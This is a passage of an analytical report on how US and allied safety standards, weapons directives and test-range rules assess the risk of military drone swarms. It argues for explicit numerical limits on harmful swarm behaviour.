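- Influential software supplies safety information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap.
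- The last category is for software with no safety impact.

Slides from NDIA, an association of American defence companies, reproduce the standard's wording for the autonomous category, which includes complex software with multiple subsystems, interacting parallel processors, multiple interfaces and time-critical safety functions. This describes a swarm fairly well, but it applies equally to software inside a single aircraft.

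Engineers combine the control category with the severity of the hazard to get a software criticality index, in which 1 is the most critical:

| Software control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

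The index sets the level of rigour, which is the analysis and testing that the programme has to do. It also sets the risk level that the programme must record if it leaves the work undefined or unfinished:

| Index | Required work | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
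| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | No safety-specific work, once safety engineers confirm the grade | None |

If the work is incomplete, the programme manager must either pay to finish it or prepare a formal risk assessment for someone to accept. Software with an index of 1 and no code analysis counts as a High risk even if it has flown 3,000 missions without a fault. This gives managers a strong incentive to finish the analysis, but because the rating measures missing work, an official who sees "High" can't tell whether the software is dangerous or the team ran out of money.

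A team can complete every task for software criticality index 1 and still not know how often the swarm will fail, because no formula converts a finished code review into a failure rate. The engineers still have to judge how much the software adds to the hazard's overall risk.

An appendix to the standard gives guidance on defects that engineers have found but not fixed. A defect is a High risk if it can lead directly to a catastrophic or critical mishap, or if no independent safeguard remains to prevent one. If one safeguard or human action remains, the risk is Serious. These levels help engineers sort defects, but they don't account for how often each defect occurs.

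### A collision-avoidance function under two classifications

Suppose twelve reusable drones, each worth $600,000, fly over an empty range. Their collision-avoidance function uses the drones' positions to steer them away from each other. A wrong command may make two drones collide, at a cost of $1.2 million. Because no one is below, the severity rating depends on the financial loss, which puts it at Critical.

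In one design, the drones fly 15 metres apart and can approach each other at 30 metres a second. After a wrong command, they could collide in half a second, which is too little time for any other device on the drone to detect the problem and act. The function is autonomous, which gives it an index of 1.

In another design, the drones fly 150 metres apart at 30 metres a second, so a wrong command leaves five seconds before a collision. Each drone also has a small separate computer with its own radar. If the radar detects another drone within 90 metres, the computer takes over and has three seconds to move the drone to a height reserved for it. This makes the function semi-autonomous, and its index falls to 2.

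| | Autonomous design | Semi-autonomous design |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 1 | 2 |
| Code analysis | Required | Not required |
| Risk level if work is incomplete | High | Serious |
| Who can accept that risk | Component acquisition executive | Program executive officer |

If the same drones fly over soldiers, falling wreckage could kill someone, so the severity becomes Catastrophic and the function has an index of 1 in both designs. The radar and the separate computer have probably made the soldiers much safer, but they haven't reduced the required work. To lower the index to 2, the designers would have to meet the conditions for redundant fault-tolerant software. In the standard's matrix, the choice between autonomous and semi-autonomous changes the index only when the severity is Critical.

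That choice also depends on the whole group of drones. The semi-autonomous category requires time for an independent safeguard to work, but the standard sets no minimum. If the separate computer got its positions from the same radio messages as the main software, a jammed channel could disable both, so the safeguard would not be independent. If two drones shared a reserved height, the safeguard could cause a collision. A reviewer who looked at only one drone's wiring diagram would miss the shared height, so testers should examine the safeguard with all twelve drones in the air before the programme claims the lower index.

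### What the standard leaves to the contract

When a contract invokes 882E without naming specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory. The standard also lists optional tasks, which a contractor has to perform only if the buyer asks for them. One of these, Task 209, is a hazard analysis for a system of systems, meaning a set of separate systems that work together. It is probably the most useful task for a swarm because it focuses on the connections between vehicles.

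MIL-STD-882E also does little to define which safety measures to use at each level of risk, according to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper from the automotive engineering society SAE. The paper draws on the car industry's safety standard to help fill the gap. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*, meant for use alongside MIL-STD-882E, gives advice on hazards specific to unmanned vehicles.

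A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Programmes must also record which AI models they used. If an AI tool rewrote the trigger for a swarm's play, a named team would still be responsible for it. Human review is a reasonable precaution, but reviewers can miss the faults that matter most in a swarm, because each line of code may look correct on its own.

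The standard also covers only mishaps, which are events that cause unintended death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Its matrix therefore applies if a munition dives on the wrong truck and kills the driver, but not if two drones take the same task, leave another undone, and their users lose the battle as a result. A programme needs separate requirements for such mission failures, even when the same fault in the task-allocation software could also cause a mishap.

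### What Directive 3000.09 requires of testing

The Department of Defense directive addresses weapons more specifically. Its testing rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever procurement route a programme uses and whether or not the Pentagon's central test offices oversee it. Once a swarm is in operational use, the rules apply even if the programme calls it a prototype.

The directive requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. Developmental tests help engineers find faults and check the design, while operational tests check whether ordinary users can carry out their mission with the system. The testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is the central difficulty with swarms. But the directive doesn't specify how to do this analysis or how much is enough.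 One team might run fifty simulated missions and another five million, with an automated search for the worst cases, and both could claim to have met the requirement.

Other requirements are easier to turn into tests. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. If a commander sets a limit of 20 minutes and an area ten kilometres wide, for example, a tester can record whether each munition stayed within both. Testers must also repeat cyber tests during development and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data.

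After the first operational tests, programmes have to check that software changes haven't weakened critical safety features. The directive requires them to use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. Each new or revised operating state, which probably includes a new play, needs its own testing, and the director of operational testing decides how much.

### The review that semi-autonomous weapons skip

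Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review if they have no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously, but they must still undergo all of the testing. According to the Air Force, Golden Horde's bombs could attack only targets that a person had selected. If so, they would not have needed the three signatures, but they would have needed analysis of emergent behaviour.

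A programme that claims the exemption should document its reasons before development and again before fielding. In the earlier case of the scattered tank formation, lawyers might disagree about whether the swarm is semi-autonomous or autonomous. That classification determines whether three of the Pentagon's most senior officials examine the swarm or it goes through ordinary procurement.

Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire at objects and not people. A swarm that intercepts incoming drones over a base could qualify, even though it would choose its own targets.

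The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this power when it rewrote the directive, and for leaving key terms ambiguous. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the testing requirements still apply. But a programme urgent enough for a waiver will be under pressure to test quickly, and the directive sets no minimum amount of testing.

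### Phrases without a number

Besides the undefined "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, the directive contains several other phrases that set no measurable limit:

| Phrase in the directive | What it applies to | What a tester would need |
|---|---|---|
| "sufficient confidence" | The result of all verification and testing | A failure rate and a confidence level |
| "sufficiently robust" | Resistance to failures | A list of conditions and the permitted loss of performance |
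| "sufficient rapidity" | Reprogramming after a fault | A time limit |
| "unacceptable levels of damage" | When an operator must be able to stop a supervised weapon | A maximum number of wrong attacks |
| "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Decisions to use force | A list of the decisions a person makes, and the time available |

The directive's phrase "sufficient confidence" is compatible with very different amounts of testing. Being 80 per cent sure that a swarm fails in fewer than 1 mission out of 100 takes 161 missions without a failure, while being 95 per cent sure that it fails in fewer than 1 out of 1,000 takes 2,995.

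There may be good reasons why the directive sets no single acceptable failure rate. It covers everything from a small drone to the guns that protect a warship, and one rate could not suit them all. It does tie the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended attack. But these differences are a reason to set several rates, one for each degree of harm, and the directive doesn't do that either.

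It does make the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. This is the strongest official sign that the Pentagon sees a need for limits. But the clause has no deadline, and its place among research priorities suggests that in 2023 the department still considered the thresholds a research problem.

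### Changes to the directive

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the policy's latest update. The deadline in President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, passed on 3 September, and no replacement seems to have been published by early December. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum also requires a review every year after that. Annual reviews could add limits as test methods improve, but a swarm that takes three years to test might have to meet three versions of the policy.

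CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the directive's new edition to define autonomous weapons more broadly. It argues that officials still apply the term mainly to the drone or munition, though the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones may be what selects those targets. If that software runs on a ground computer and officials don't regard it as part of a weapon, they may test each drone thoroughly but never apply the directive's rules to the software that coordinates them.

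Congress may also write some of the policy into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. A tester could check that each feature exists. The records would be especially useful for a swarm, because investigators could compare the information each vehicle acted on. But requiring a stop command doesn't establish how reliably it must work, and a command that reaches 47 of 50 drones could satisfy a loosely worded law.

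### The 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing is much more practical than the directive. It recommends quantifying risks, certifying systems task by task and using assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link each safety claim to its evidence. For a swarm, an assurance case might support the claim "no vehicle leaves the area" with a proof about the boundary monitor, flight data on braking distances and a test of the monitor's separate power supply.

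The guidebook states that it is not a directive, so any figure a programme took from it would be advice until a contract, a requirement or an official made it binding. Its growth curves also depend on a target that someone with authority has to set.

The guidebook's account of how the Pentagon writes requirements may explain why performance targets are scarce. Instruction 5000.89, the general rule on testing, requires developmental testing to begin while people are still writing the requirements, partly to make the important technical ones measurable and testable. But the guidebook acknowledges that, for traditional systems, testers have often had little part in this. A tester involved at that stage might have asked what "coordinate effectively" meant, or how many unassigned targets the users could tolerate. Once the swarm reaches a test range, changing the requirement may mean renegotiating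 the contract.

The guidebook also describes an international declaration on military AI, which the US government issued in 2023 and 58 countries had endorsed. The declaration calls for appropriate and rigorous testing throughout a system's life. According to the guidebook, testers therefore have to examine the most dangerous uses as well as the most common ones. This is good advice for swarms, because a mission over a town may be rare but could do far more harm than a hundred missions at sea. The guidebook's summary of the declaration does not include a failure rate.

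### Who tests, and how independently

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's main independent judge of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the director oversees the standards for operational tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The director also approves test plans for the largest programmes and others the office chooses to oversee, and evaluates whether their testing gives sufficient confidence. A December 2024 manual covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Cheap swarms may well fall outside the director's oversight, in which case the military service that wants the swarm also judges its tests.

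In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. Supporters of the cut argued that the office duplicated work the services already did. But the rules require "sufficient confidence" without giving a number, so a good decision depends on people with the time and expertise to examine the evidence. The office's smaller size would matter less if the directive contained measurable limits that anyone could check.

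On 30 September 2026 Hegseth also launched Project Agincourt, a plan to set up an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that a new portfolio office for unmanned systems will handle developmental testing, and a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. Putting operational testing and deployment in the same task force should help testers and operators share lessons faster, but the people who report a swarm's failures may also be the ones who want to deploy it.

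A Senate proposal would give a robotics command its own operational test authority, though the House had not agreed to it. The Army has separately ordered changes, including a single acquisition executive for autonomy. That official would probably be the one to accept risks rated Serious, because the job resembles that of a program executive officer.

The project's leaders say competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers, according to a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Competitions are good for choosing between swarms, but they don't establish how much risk is acceptable. If one swarm attacks the wrong target in 1 mission out of 50 and its rival does so in 1 out of 20, the Pentagon should prefer the first, but 1 in 50 may still be too many. Combat provides the most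 realistic evidence, but it comes too late, because the safety standard requires an official to accept the risk before people are exposed to it.

### Counting delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that approvers will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to "low or manageable risk". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that the Pentagon had issued a corrected copy of the memorandum by 10 November.

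The memorandum doesn't cover attack swarms, but the argument about delay applies to them too. If soldiers are dying because they lack a swarm, more will die during another year of testing. A fair comparison requires estimates of both the deaths caused by delay and the deaths caused by software failures. Suppose a year's delay would lead to ten deaths, and the swarm would fly 1,000 missions in that year, with each harmful failure killing two people. Early use would save lives overall only if the swarm failed harmfully in fewer than 5 missions, or 0.5 per cent. Without some limit on the failure rate, an official can't tell which choice is safer.

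"Manageable" is not one of the four risk levels in 882E, so an approver could reasonably read it as Medium, or as Serious with a few precautions. The memorandum also bars a service from repeating another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids waste for a single interceptor. If officials applied the same rule to swarms, they would have to decide whether going from 12 vehicles to 50 is a material change. The effects of radio congestion suggest that it often would be.

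### Whether a published limit exists

It is largely true that US rules establish who may accept risk, but not how much risk is acceptable for swarm behaviour. The claim needs some care because a procedure for accepting risk, a required amount of work and a tolerable frequency of harm are easy to confuse.

The procedure is public and fairly clear. An outsider can look up which official must accept a Serious risk and which weapons need approval from three senior officials.

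Public rules also require certain kinds of analysis and testing, but they mostly don't specify how much. For the most critical software, 882E requires code analysis and in-depth safety testing without setting a number of test runs. The directive requires analysis of emergent behaviour but doesn't specify a method. Good programmes will fill these gaps in their contracts and test plans.

Neither 882E nor the directive sets a maximum frequency for harmful group behaviour. The closest figure is the standard's one in a million, which marks the upper limit of its Improbable category, though people sometimes treat it as a safety target. A Catastrophic hazard below that figure is still a Medium risk that the programme manager has to accept, and a system with one far above it can proceed if a senior enough official accepts the risk. The figure also describes the probability of a hazard over an item's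 life, and the standard doesn't specify how to apply it to fifty vehicles that can fail together.

A real limit would have to state the harmful event, the rate, the unit of exposure and the conditions. With invented numbers, it might read: "A swarm of up to 50 munitions shall attack an unselected target in fewer than 1 mission out of 10,000, with up to 30 per cent message loss." A single public requirement of this form that is binding on a military swarm would disprove the claim for that kind of swarm.

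Such limits may already exist without being public. The Joint Chiefs assess key performance parameters, the requirements that a weapon must meet, for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The Pentagon often classifies such details or restricts them to the programme, because knowing how much jamming a swarm can tolerate, for example, would help an enemy. Officials could therefore be applying strict numerical limits that outsiders cannot see, or signing off without any, which the public rules would also allow.

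## Risk limits used elsewhere and proposals for swarm software

US test ranges publish limits on the danger a flight may pose to people, and NATO countries certify large military drones against a shared airworthiness code. A programme setting a risk limit for its swarm could borrow from both. But they mostly cover the danger from a vehicle that strays or falls, and a swarm can attack the wrong target even when every vehicle in it flies correctly. Officials and researchers have therefore proposed other benchmarks for autonomous systems, such as the performance of trained people.

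### Casualty limits on US test ranges

Standard 321, the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), limits both the risk to any one person and the expected number of casualties among everyone exposed:

| Limit | General public | Mission staff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a casualty for one person, per mission | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected casualties in total, per mission | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
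| Expected casualties in total, per year | 0.003 | 0.03 |

Under the council's policy, the public should face no more risk than they already do from comparable activities they did not choose. Staff should face no more risk than people in comparable high-risk jobs. The limits are therefore based on risks that society already tolerates and regulates outside the test range.

To see how the limits apply to a group, suppose each munition in a rocket-launched swarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the cleared area, and each one that leaves causes 0.05 casualties on average. One munition contributes 0.00005 expected casualties, half the public limit. Twelve contribute 0.0006, six times the limit. The total is the same even if one software fault sends all twelve astray together, because expected casualties add up whether or not the failures are independent.

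An average doesn't show how many people could be hurt at once. Twelve munitions landing on one village would be a different kind of disaster from twelve separate accidents over many years. The standard has separate criteria for catastrophes and recommends precautions against them even when the expected number of casualties is low. A limit for swarms would need something similar, since vehicles that run the same code can fail together.

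The council acknowledges that these calculations are rough. For rocket launches, the 90 per cent confidence bounds on a computed risk can span several orders of magnitude. A range can skip the uncertainty calculation only if the computed risk is below a third of the collective limit, a threshold of about 0.000033 expected casualties for the public. The computed risk for the single munition in the example is above that threshold, so the range should also calculate the uncertainty in its estimate.

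Standard 321 covers rockets, artillery, missile intercepts and space launches, but it excludes drones. For experimental drones, it refers ranges to the Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), known as 323. Two swarms with the same software could therefore face different limits if one consisted of rockets and the other of drones. The Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that oversees test ranges, lists both documents among its range standards.

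Under 323, a drone test must be no riskier than a test of a piloted aircraft. The simplest way to comply is to keep the drone over unpopulated ground. Otherwise, the range has to show that it expects less than one casualty in a million flight hours, or make a qualitative case if it lacks the data. Under the same document, test teams should also identify software hazards and common-mode failures, and plan for unexpected behaviour, all of which matter for swarms.

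The number of expected casualties the figure allows for a swarm depends on how the range counts flight hours. Fifty drones that fly for an hour could count as 50 flight hours, which would allow 0.00005 expected casualties. If the range treats the swarm as one aircraft, the same hour allows only 0.000001. Because 323 is meant to answer the question "Is this vehicle safe to fly on my range?", it suits a single drone better than a group. A range that tests swarms should decide how to count flight hours before anyone does the calculation.

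Both documents are advisory. A range commander can accept a higher risk if the mission warrants it, but should understand the extra risk and the expected benefit and record the decision in a formal waiver. Standard 321 adds that "acceptable" means "tolerable", because no injury is routine or permissible.

### Failure rates in drone airworthiness

Airworthiness codes usually limit the rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour. Engineers list the ways the aircraft could fail, grade each by its consequences and show that the worst are rare enough. NATO's main code for military drones is STANAG 4671. An early draft, *UAV Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2007), covered fixed-wing drones of 150 to 20,000 kilograms that regularly share airspace with other aircraft.

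Suppose a code allows one catastrophic failure per million flight hours. Fifty drones that each fly for two hours use 100 flight hours, so a swarm that just meets the limit has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a drone in each mission, if failures are independent. If all the failures come from one shared fault, each drone still meets the limit, but the swarm loses all fifty at once in one mission out of 500,000. An official would want to know which case applies, but can't tell from the failure rate for one drone because it is the same in both.

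The allowed rate can also depend on where the aircraft flies. The European Defence Agency's *MIL-UAS-SPECIFIC*, a method for assessing the risk of military drones, includes a maximum allowable probability of catastrophic failure in its treatment of airspace categories. It also estimates how often drones would encounter other aircraft. This precedent is useful for swarms because a limit that varies with the surroundings is easier to defend than a single limit for every mission.

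The current third edition of STANAG 4671 leaves out much of what makes a swarm difficult. DASA's *Certified Category UAS*, guidance from Australia's military aviation regulator, lists the exclusions, among them:

- releasing weapons
- cyber security
- avoiding other aircraft
- the drone's specific military role
- flight in which the crew cannot predict the drone's actions

A swarm that reassigns its own tasks in flight could easily fall under the last of these. NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), which contains the code, warns that cyber security may create unique safety risks, although the code does not cover it.

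DASA accepts the code only with additions. For armed drones, it tells designers to consider independent interlocks on weapon release and a predetermined safe state for weapons when the radio link fails. DASA also notes that the code assumes a design, role and environment that are not too novel, and says it may find the code insufficient in some cases. In about 2021, the code had been used little and had no proven safety record. According to DASA, the code requires designers to reduce risk to a level acceptable to the certifying authority, so an official makes the final judgement, as in the American system-safety standard.

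NATO's *Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2014), since replaced by later editions, was a separate code for smaller drones. Its main requirements covered fixed-wing drones of up to 150 kilograms with an impact energy above 66 joules. A half-kilogram drone hitting something at 16 metres a second carries 64 joules, just under the threshold, while a two-kilogram drone at 20 metres a second carries 400. A swarm of quadrotors would need a different code because quadrotors have no fixed wing. There is little reason to hold a bomb that flies once, over a battlefield, to any code for regular flight in shared airspace.

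### The British duty to keep reducing risk

British law instead requires people who create a risk to make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, describes three bands of risk under ALARP: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. In the tolerable band, those responsible must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far too much for the danger it removes.

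The British duty corrects a weakness of fixed limits. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 missions and a swarm just meets it. Its developers then discover that a £500 software check would halve the failure rate. Under a fixed limit they would have no reason to add the check, but the British duty would require it. If the only remaining improvement were a second radar on each of fifty drones, at £40,000 apiece, they could argue that £2 million was too much for a small gain.

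The duty works well for a boundary monitor or a stronger motor because engineers can estimate how much each one helps. It is harder to apply to a swarm's tactics, because engineers can't work out the value of a safeguard against switching plays at the wrong time unless they know how often the swarm does so. The bands also need boundaries, which the principle does not provide for swarms. US ranges combine the two approaches, since standard 321 sets numerical limits and also calls for ranges to keep reducing risk as far as reasonably practical.

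The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies across defence. A policy that broad can set responsibilities and processes, but each programme would still have to decide how often its swarm may leave a target uncovered or attack the wrong one. For test flights, the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA 03.OME Part 3 (JSP 403)* (2019) has a chapter on unmanned aircraft that covers airspace and range safety management.

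### Failures that these limits do not count

Suppose the jamming failure described earlier happens on an empty range, with twelve munitions that should attack a dummy radar and a dummy command post. Each munition acts as if it were the only one left, so all twelve hit the radar. Nobody is hurt, nothing lands outside the cleared ground, and no vehicle malfunctions. The test stays within the casualty limit and does not raise the catastrophic-failure rate, even though the swarm chose the wrong tactic and left the command post standing.

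The casualty figure is low because the range is cleared of people. If a fault occurs in one mission out of ten and nobody is within reach, the expected number of casualties is zero. Over a town where the same fault would hurt two people on average, the expected number is 0.2 per mission, or 2,000 times the public limit for a range. An official therefore can't use the range's safety figures to judge the software for combat.

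The structure of the range standard is still worth copying. A limit for an armed swarm could cap the expected number of wrong attacks per mission, as the standard caps expected casualties, and separately cap the chance of several wrong attacks in one mission. To illustrate with invented figures, it might allow an average of 0.001 wrong attacks per mission, and three or more in the same mission only once in 100,000 missions. Testers could then count wrong attacks on dummy targets, which would not count toward a casualty limit because they hurt no one.

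### Matching trained people

The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems suggests basing such figures on the standards that human operators meet in training, and requiring the machine to equal or exceed them. For example, if trained observers must locate a target to within 50 metres in nine attempts out of ten, a drone that locates targets would have to do at least as well.

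This method is appealing because the military has already accepted the figure for a person doing the same job. It suits single tasks such as locating a target, reading a map or landing on a ship. Range standard 323 uses a rough version of this comparison by requiring a drone test to be no riskier than a test of a piloted aircraft.

This method is much less suitable for the behaviour of a whole swarm. No person coordinates fifty aircraft by exchanging bids several times a second, so testers would have to choose a substitute, such as four pilots flying together, and the choice would affect the result. The guidebook acknowledges that relevant human standards may not exist, that some need expert interpretation, and that they may be hard to adapt to new capabilities. Its tools for the method are still in development.

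Training standards also depend on common knowledge about people. An examiner who watches a pilot fly ten good sorties can assume that a late message would not lead the pilot to attack a friendly airfield. Ten good missions by a swarm do not justify that assumption, because the swarm may match the pilot on everything the examiner measured and still have a fault that no pilot would have.

Swarms with the same average error rate as human crews may also share faults that cause many of them to fail at once. Human crews who each attack the wrong target once in 1,000 missions will mostly do so on different days, but a new kind of decoy might fool many identical swarms on the same night. A military that used human performance as its benchmark would also need to know how often trained crews attack the wrong target under similar conditions, and it may not have reliable records of this.

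### Certification task by task

The guidebook also recommends certifying an autonomous system for particular tasks, as people earn qualifications in stages. A swarm might first get a certificate to search open country, then one to relay messages, and only later one to attack. Testers break each task into smaller parts, choose measures such as accuracy, time and safety, and repeat the tests as the system improves. They certify the system only for tasks on which it has proved trustworthy enough.

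Certifying each task separately suits a playbook because each play is already a defined task. It would let a military use the plays that work without waiting for the rest. A certificate could also state its conditions, such as "search with up to 12 drones and up to 20 per cent message loss", so nobody mistakes it for approval to use fifty drones under heavy jamming.

Switches between plays need certificates as well. A playbook with six plays has 6 × 5 = 30 possible switches, and a swarm can pass the tests for all six plays and still split into two groups during a switch. Testers could certify the switches separately, starting with those that lead to an attack. They would need to fly each switch with some messages lost and some vehicles missing.

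A software update may invalidate some certificates. The guidebook recommends isolating critical code from the rest, so that a change to non-critical code needs only limited testing. In a swarm, the boundary between them is hard to draw. A team might reasonably call the code that assigns tasks non-critical for flight, because it plays no part in keeping a drone in the air. But that code determines where the munitions go, so it should count as critical for any certificate that covers an attack.

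The guidebook's description of the method gives no pass marks. It also allows certification standards to change as the technology and the tests do. That is sensible for a young field, but a programme under pressure could lower the mark after its swarm narrowly missed it. This would be harder if the mark were set before the test and someone outside the programme had to approve any change.

### An assurance case with an independent reviewer

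An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For a swarm, the main claim might be "the munitions attack only selected targets". It would depend on at least four others:

- every munition carries the correct target list
- nobody can forge a change to the list
- the sensors distinguish the selected targets from similar objects
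- a munition that cannot find its target flies to a safe impact point

The team would support these claims with evidence such as a check of the loaded files, an attempted cyber attack, sensor tests and a proof about the fallback. AERoS, the process for robot swarms described earlier, could help turn hazards of the whole group into claims that testers can measure. Teams following the guidebook also record possible "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. One defeater here is that some munitions may not receive a late change to the target list and may attack a target that the operator has removed.

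Edwards Air Force Base uses independent reviewers for test safety. Demsher lists a technical reviewer, an operations reviewer and a board chairperson, with separate approval routes for low, medium and high risk. A similar panel could judge a swarm's assurance case before fielding. It should include someone who did not work on the swarm and has time to look for defeaters, because the developers have an incentive to stop looking.

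Doubts about the smaller claims add up. If the reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each of the four, and the doubts are unrelated, they should be only 0.95⁴ = 81 per cent confident that all four hold. With ten such claims, the figure falls to 60 per cent. A long document full of well-supported claims can therefore support the main one only weakly. The guidebook acknowledges that overall confidence is difficult to calculate, and that large cases take a lot of work and become hard to manage.

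An independent reviewer can find a gap in an argument but cannot determine from it how much risk the military should accept. Two reviewers could agree that a swarm attacks the wrong target in about 1 in 2,000 missions and disagree about whether that is acceptable. The method is probably most useful when the main claim already sets a risk limit, because the reviewers then only have to decide whether the evidence shows that the swarm meets it.

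### Thresholds agreed by many parties

Blanchard and colleagues want a wider group to decide how much risk is acceptable. They adapt an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change method that assesses risk by combining the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability and the available responses. For an autonomous weapon, the hazard includes its warhead, range and degree of autonomy. The responses include geofencing, remote shutdown and limits on how long the weapon operates.

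They place the result in a matrix of severity and likelihood with four ratings: negligible, low, high and extreme. The matrix also accounts for how much the assessors know. If they think wrong targeting is unlikely but have weak evidence, they can rate it one likelihood band higher. This is valuable for swarms because an untested swarm and a thoroughly tested one might otherwise get the same rating.

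The example matrix is much too coarse for weapons. Its likelihood scale runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) in five equal bands, so the lowest band covers every probability up to one in five. The matrix rates serious harm in that band as "negligible", so a swarm that caused serious harm in one mission out of six would be rated a negligible risk. The researchers offer the matrix as a starting point and cite known criticisms of such tools, but any version for real use would need much finer bands at the bottom, where the important differences between weapons lie.

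The next step is to compare the risk with what people value. The researchers borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wₓ) / (C × Wᵧ)

In this formula, I is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and Wₓ is the general weight of that principle. C is how important the weapon is to a competing interest, such as national security, and Wᵧ is the general weight of that interest. A high result favours protecting the principle, and a low one favours tolerating the weapon.

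Suppose a forum gives both general weights a value of 4. If the interference is 2 and the military importance is 4, the result is 8/16 = 0.5, which favours the weapon. If the interference rises to 16, the result is 64/16 = 4, which favours the principle. The result depends on the values chosen, and Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign any to legal or ethical principles, saying that there is no consensus on the risk of autonomous weapons and that people could see the values as arbitrary.

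The researchers would leave the decision to a legitimate forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations. It could consider people whom a weapons programme normally leaves out, such as those who live where the swarm would be used. But the researchers acknowledge that an international community is hard to define for this purpose. Countries that expect to fight with swarms would probably choose very different weights from those that expect to be attacked by them.

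### The dispute over a fixed number

A commander under attack can reasonably accept more risk than one running an exercise, so a single risk limit for every situation would be too strict during an attack or too loose during an exercise. Commanders already weigh such risks when they use artillery near their own troops.

Any particular limit can also look arbitrary. In 2024 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, consulted on proposed rules for high-risk civil drones, with a catastrophic-failure threshold of 10⁻⁸ in one category. Several of the 12 commenters questioned the reasons for the thresholds, and there were concerns that they were arbitrary. A number can also suggest more precision than the evidence supports, and a programme may be tempted to adjust its assumptions until the calculated risk is just below the limit. In war, the enemy may adapt and make earlier estimates useless.

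But a commander cannot weigh a probability that nobody has estimated. Suppose testers estimate that a swarm attacks an unselected target in 1 mission out of 5,000, and a military has set a different limit for each situation. The limits below are invented:

| Situation | Limit | Does the swarm meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise near a town | 1 in 100,000 | No |
| Planned strike with other weapons available | 1 in 10,000 | No |
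| Defence of a base under attack | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |

The limits allow for circumstances, and the same estimate is useful for all three decisions. Without the estimate, the base commander would know what losses an enemy attack might cause but not what the swarm might do, and would have to rely on the manufacturer's reputation or a few good demonstrations.

Test ranges combine a numerical risk limit, set by the range standard, with the judgement of the commander, who may exceed it for a good reason recorded in writing. The limit is useful even if the exact figure is debatable, because it determines when someone has to stop and explain. A published limit for swarms could work the same way, with a quick waiver for units under attack.

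The objection about false precision is harder to answer. If a swarm's estimated risk is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1 million, it could pass or fail every limit in the table. Reporting both figures at least shows the commander that the evidence is poor. A military could also copy the test ranges' rule and require a closer look at the uncertainty whenever the best estimate is a third of the limit or more. For failures that depend on the enemy's choices, testers can probably do no better than a limit under stated conditions, such as a given level of jamming.

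### Ruling out unpredictable weapons

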